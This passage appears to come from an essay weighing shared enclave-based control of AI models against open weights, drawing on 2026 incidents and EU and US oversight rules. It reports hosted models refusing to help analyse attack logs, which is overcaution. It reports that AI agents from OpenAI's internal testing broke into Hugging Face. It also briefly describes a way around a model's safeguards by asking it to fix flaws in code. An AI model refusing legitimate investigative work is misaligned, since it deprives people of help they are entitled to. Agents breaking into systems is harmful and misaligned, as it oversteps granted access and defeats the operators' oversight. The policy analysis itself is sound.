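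The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows why running a model independently can matter in an emergency. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), commercial models refused to help investigate because the logs were full of attack commands and the guardrails could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. This also kept the attacker's data and the credentials in the logs on Hugging Face's systems.

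OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* blames the refusal on a lack of input verification. If Hugging Face could have proved that the logs came from its own servers and that an authorised team was studying them, the provider might have made a narrow exception. This could work if both sides prepared for it in advance. But the attacker had stolen credentials from Hugging Face, so the provider would also have needed to be sure the request wasn't from the attacker. Hugging Face recommends having a suitable model ready to run before an incident, and adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

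### The June 2026 suspension

Advocates of open weights also worry about losing access altogether. Everybody lost access to Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, when a US government order led the company to turn them off. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order arrived on 12 June and also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company's other models kept running.

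The letter did not give specific reasons. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that other public models could find the same flaws without any such trick. It supported letting the government block unsafe models, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

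The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic said Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). A small group of American cybersecurity firms had regained access to Mythos 5 the week before. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and work with it on protocols for future models. The Commerce Department kept the option of restoring the ban, a power some European lawmakers called a "kill switch". *Dependence Day?* (French AI and Digital Council, 2026) warned that locking down the best models would make independent audits harder.

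Shared control would probably not have prevented the suspension. An ethics committee's vote can't override an export order, and Anthropic would have had to obey the order whether its model ran in an enclave or on an ordinary server. An enclave in Europe with mostly European approvers might have kept running, but a government worried about foreign access would be unlikely to let the weights leave the country. The enclave would also depend on Intel, AMD or Nvidia, all American companies, for its attestation keys and security updates.

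Nobody could have switched off downloaded weights in this way. But they protect a user's access only to the model the user already has, and only if the user can afford the hardware to run it. The user may never get the next version. OpenMined's post mentions reports that China is considering limits on foreign access to its most capable systems, and that the US may restrict Chinese open-weight models.

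### The case for being able to stop

The same permanence is the main argument against publishing a dangerous model. A developer that discovers it has misjudged a published model can do little except warn people, whereas approvers who discover they have misjudged a project can refuse its next request. Licences are a weak substitute for that power. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes despite terms forbidding it. They add that the lack of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety, because models are improving quickly and the first clear warning could come after a release.

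Keeping the weights private does not guarantee control either. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of OpenAI's internal testing, so a vote on outside users' requests would not have stopped them.

Shared control also loses much of its value if another developer publishes an equally capable model. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company may freely release what another considers too dangerous. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only about three months on at least one measure, so a careful panel might delay misuse by no more than that.

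Delaying open release can still be useful. Özcan and colleagues propose deciding how openly to release each model according to evidence of its safety. An enclave could be an early stage in such a scheme, letting outsiders use and test a new model for some months before anyone decides whether to publish it. This would suit a developer unsure about a model much better than permanent voting would. People who need the newest model on their own machines would have to wait, and would get it only if the tests went well.

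### Who can make a developer take part?

OpenMined wrote that a company might load its model into an enclave "voluntarily or by some other means". EU law is the strongest of those other means so far. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to general-purpose models for evaluation, order corrective measures, and fine a provider €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

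*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission ask for a model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and any access the company's own employees have. Technical constraints must not materially impede the evaluation, so a company probably couldn't insist on an enclave in which it could veto every test. The Commission may also tell the company to turn off logs that would record what evaluators do. Normally the Commission would have to trust the company to obey, but an enclave with the right software would let it check that the logs were off.

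It is unclear how often the European Commission will use these powers. Before August, it depended on companies offering access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* describes OpenAI volunteering access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had not led to access to its Mythos model. The Commission still calls technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice".

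The EU's voluntary code of practice covers independent evaluators as well as regulators. Companies that sign it agree to give enough outside evaluators free access to their most advanced models, including versions with minimal safeguards, unless an equally safe model is already available. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists an API and dedicated hardware among the permitted forms of access, so an enclave could qualify. Signatories may not train on the evaluators' questions without consent or retaliate against good-faith testing, and they should normally allow evaluators to publish within 30 business days. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

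Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a US federal law that would go further. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the most advanced models, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports, and the government could block unsafe ones. Evaluators would also work inside companies with roughly the same access as employees. Some members of Congress instead want to ban superintelligent AI outright, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

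These laws and proposals would let outsiders inspect a model and, in some cases, stop its release. None would give a regulator or a committee a regular vote on who uses the model, which OpenMined's design requires. A company would have to give up that control voluntarily, and it has an obvious commercial reason not to.

Anthropic has voluntarily started to give outside evaluators access. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. An enclave could complement this arrangement by letting METR run tests that depend on the architecture without seeing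 it.

### Who hosts, pays and holds the switch?

If the company or a regulator hosts the enclave, the host can switch it off after losing a vote, which gives it a veto under any voting rule. An independent data centre would be fairer, and using several centres in different countries would make the service harder to stop, but each additional site would give attackers another chance to steal the weights.

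The host could also stop because the money ran out. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that independent evaluation has no settled funding system. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for it. Shared control of everyday use would cost more than occasional tests, because enclaves would have to handle all of a model's traffic.

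Customers could pay for the computing, as they do now. Paying the approvers is harder, because they may hesitate to refuse a profitable use if they depend on the company for their income. A levy on all large developers, paid out by a public body, would reduce that dependence. Governments could fund the approvers directly, but the June suspension gives users abroad a reason to distrust approvers who answer to one government.

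### OpenMined's forecast, two years on

OpenMined forecast in 2024 that, with proper investment, enclaves would be ready at scale in two to three years, and for the hardware that was a good forecast. WhatsApp and Google already use enclaves to process private data for the public, and evaluators have used them to test a closed Gemini model and a very large open-weight model. But in these systems the enclave protects users' data or carries out a particular test. In the published trials, the parties approved one evaluation at a time and did not vote on a model's everyday use.

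Retrieval models are further behind. Researchers have tested Co-LMLM and GRAM's separate modules only in models far smaller than the leading ones. In its post on the Hugging Face incident, OpenMined says it is "now testing" attribution-based control, its newer plan for dividing control among data owners.

The forecast has until 2027 to come true, and it is hard to prove wrong because it is conditional on investment. The enclave half could plausibly be ready by then for a small panel that approves research projects on one model, since the remaining work is mostly software and negotiation. The combined design needs a leading developer to train a new model with separable parts, and none has announced plans to do so.
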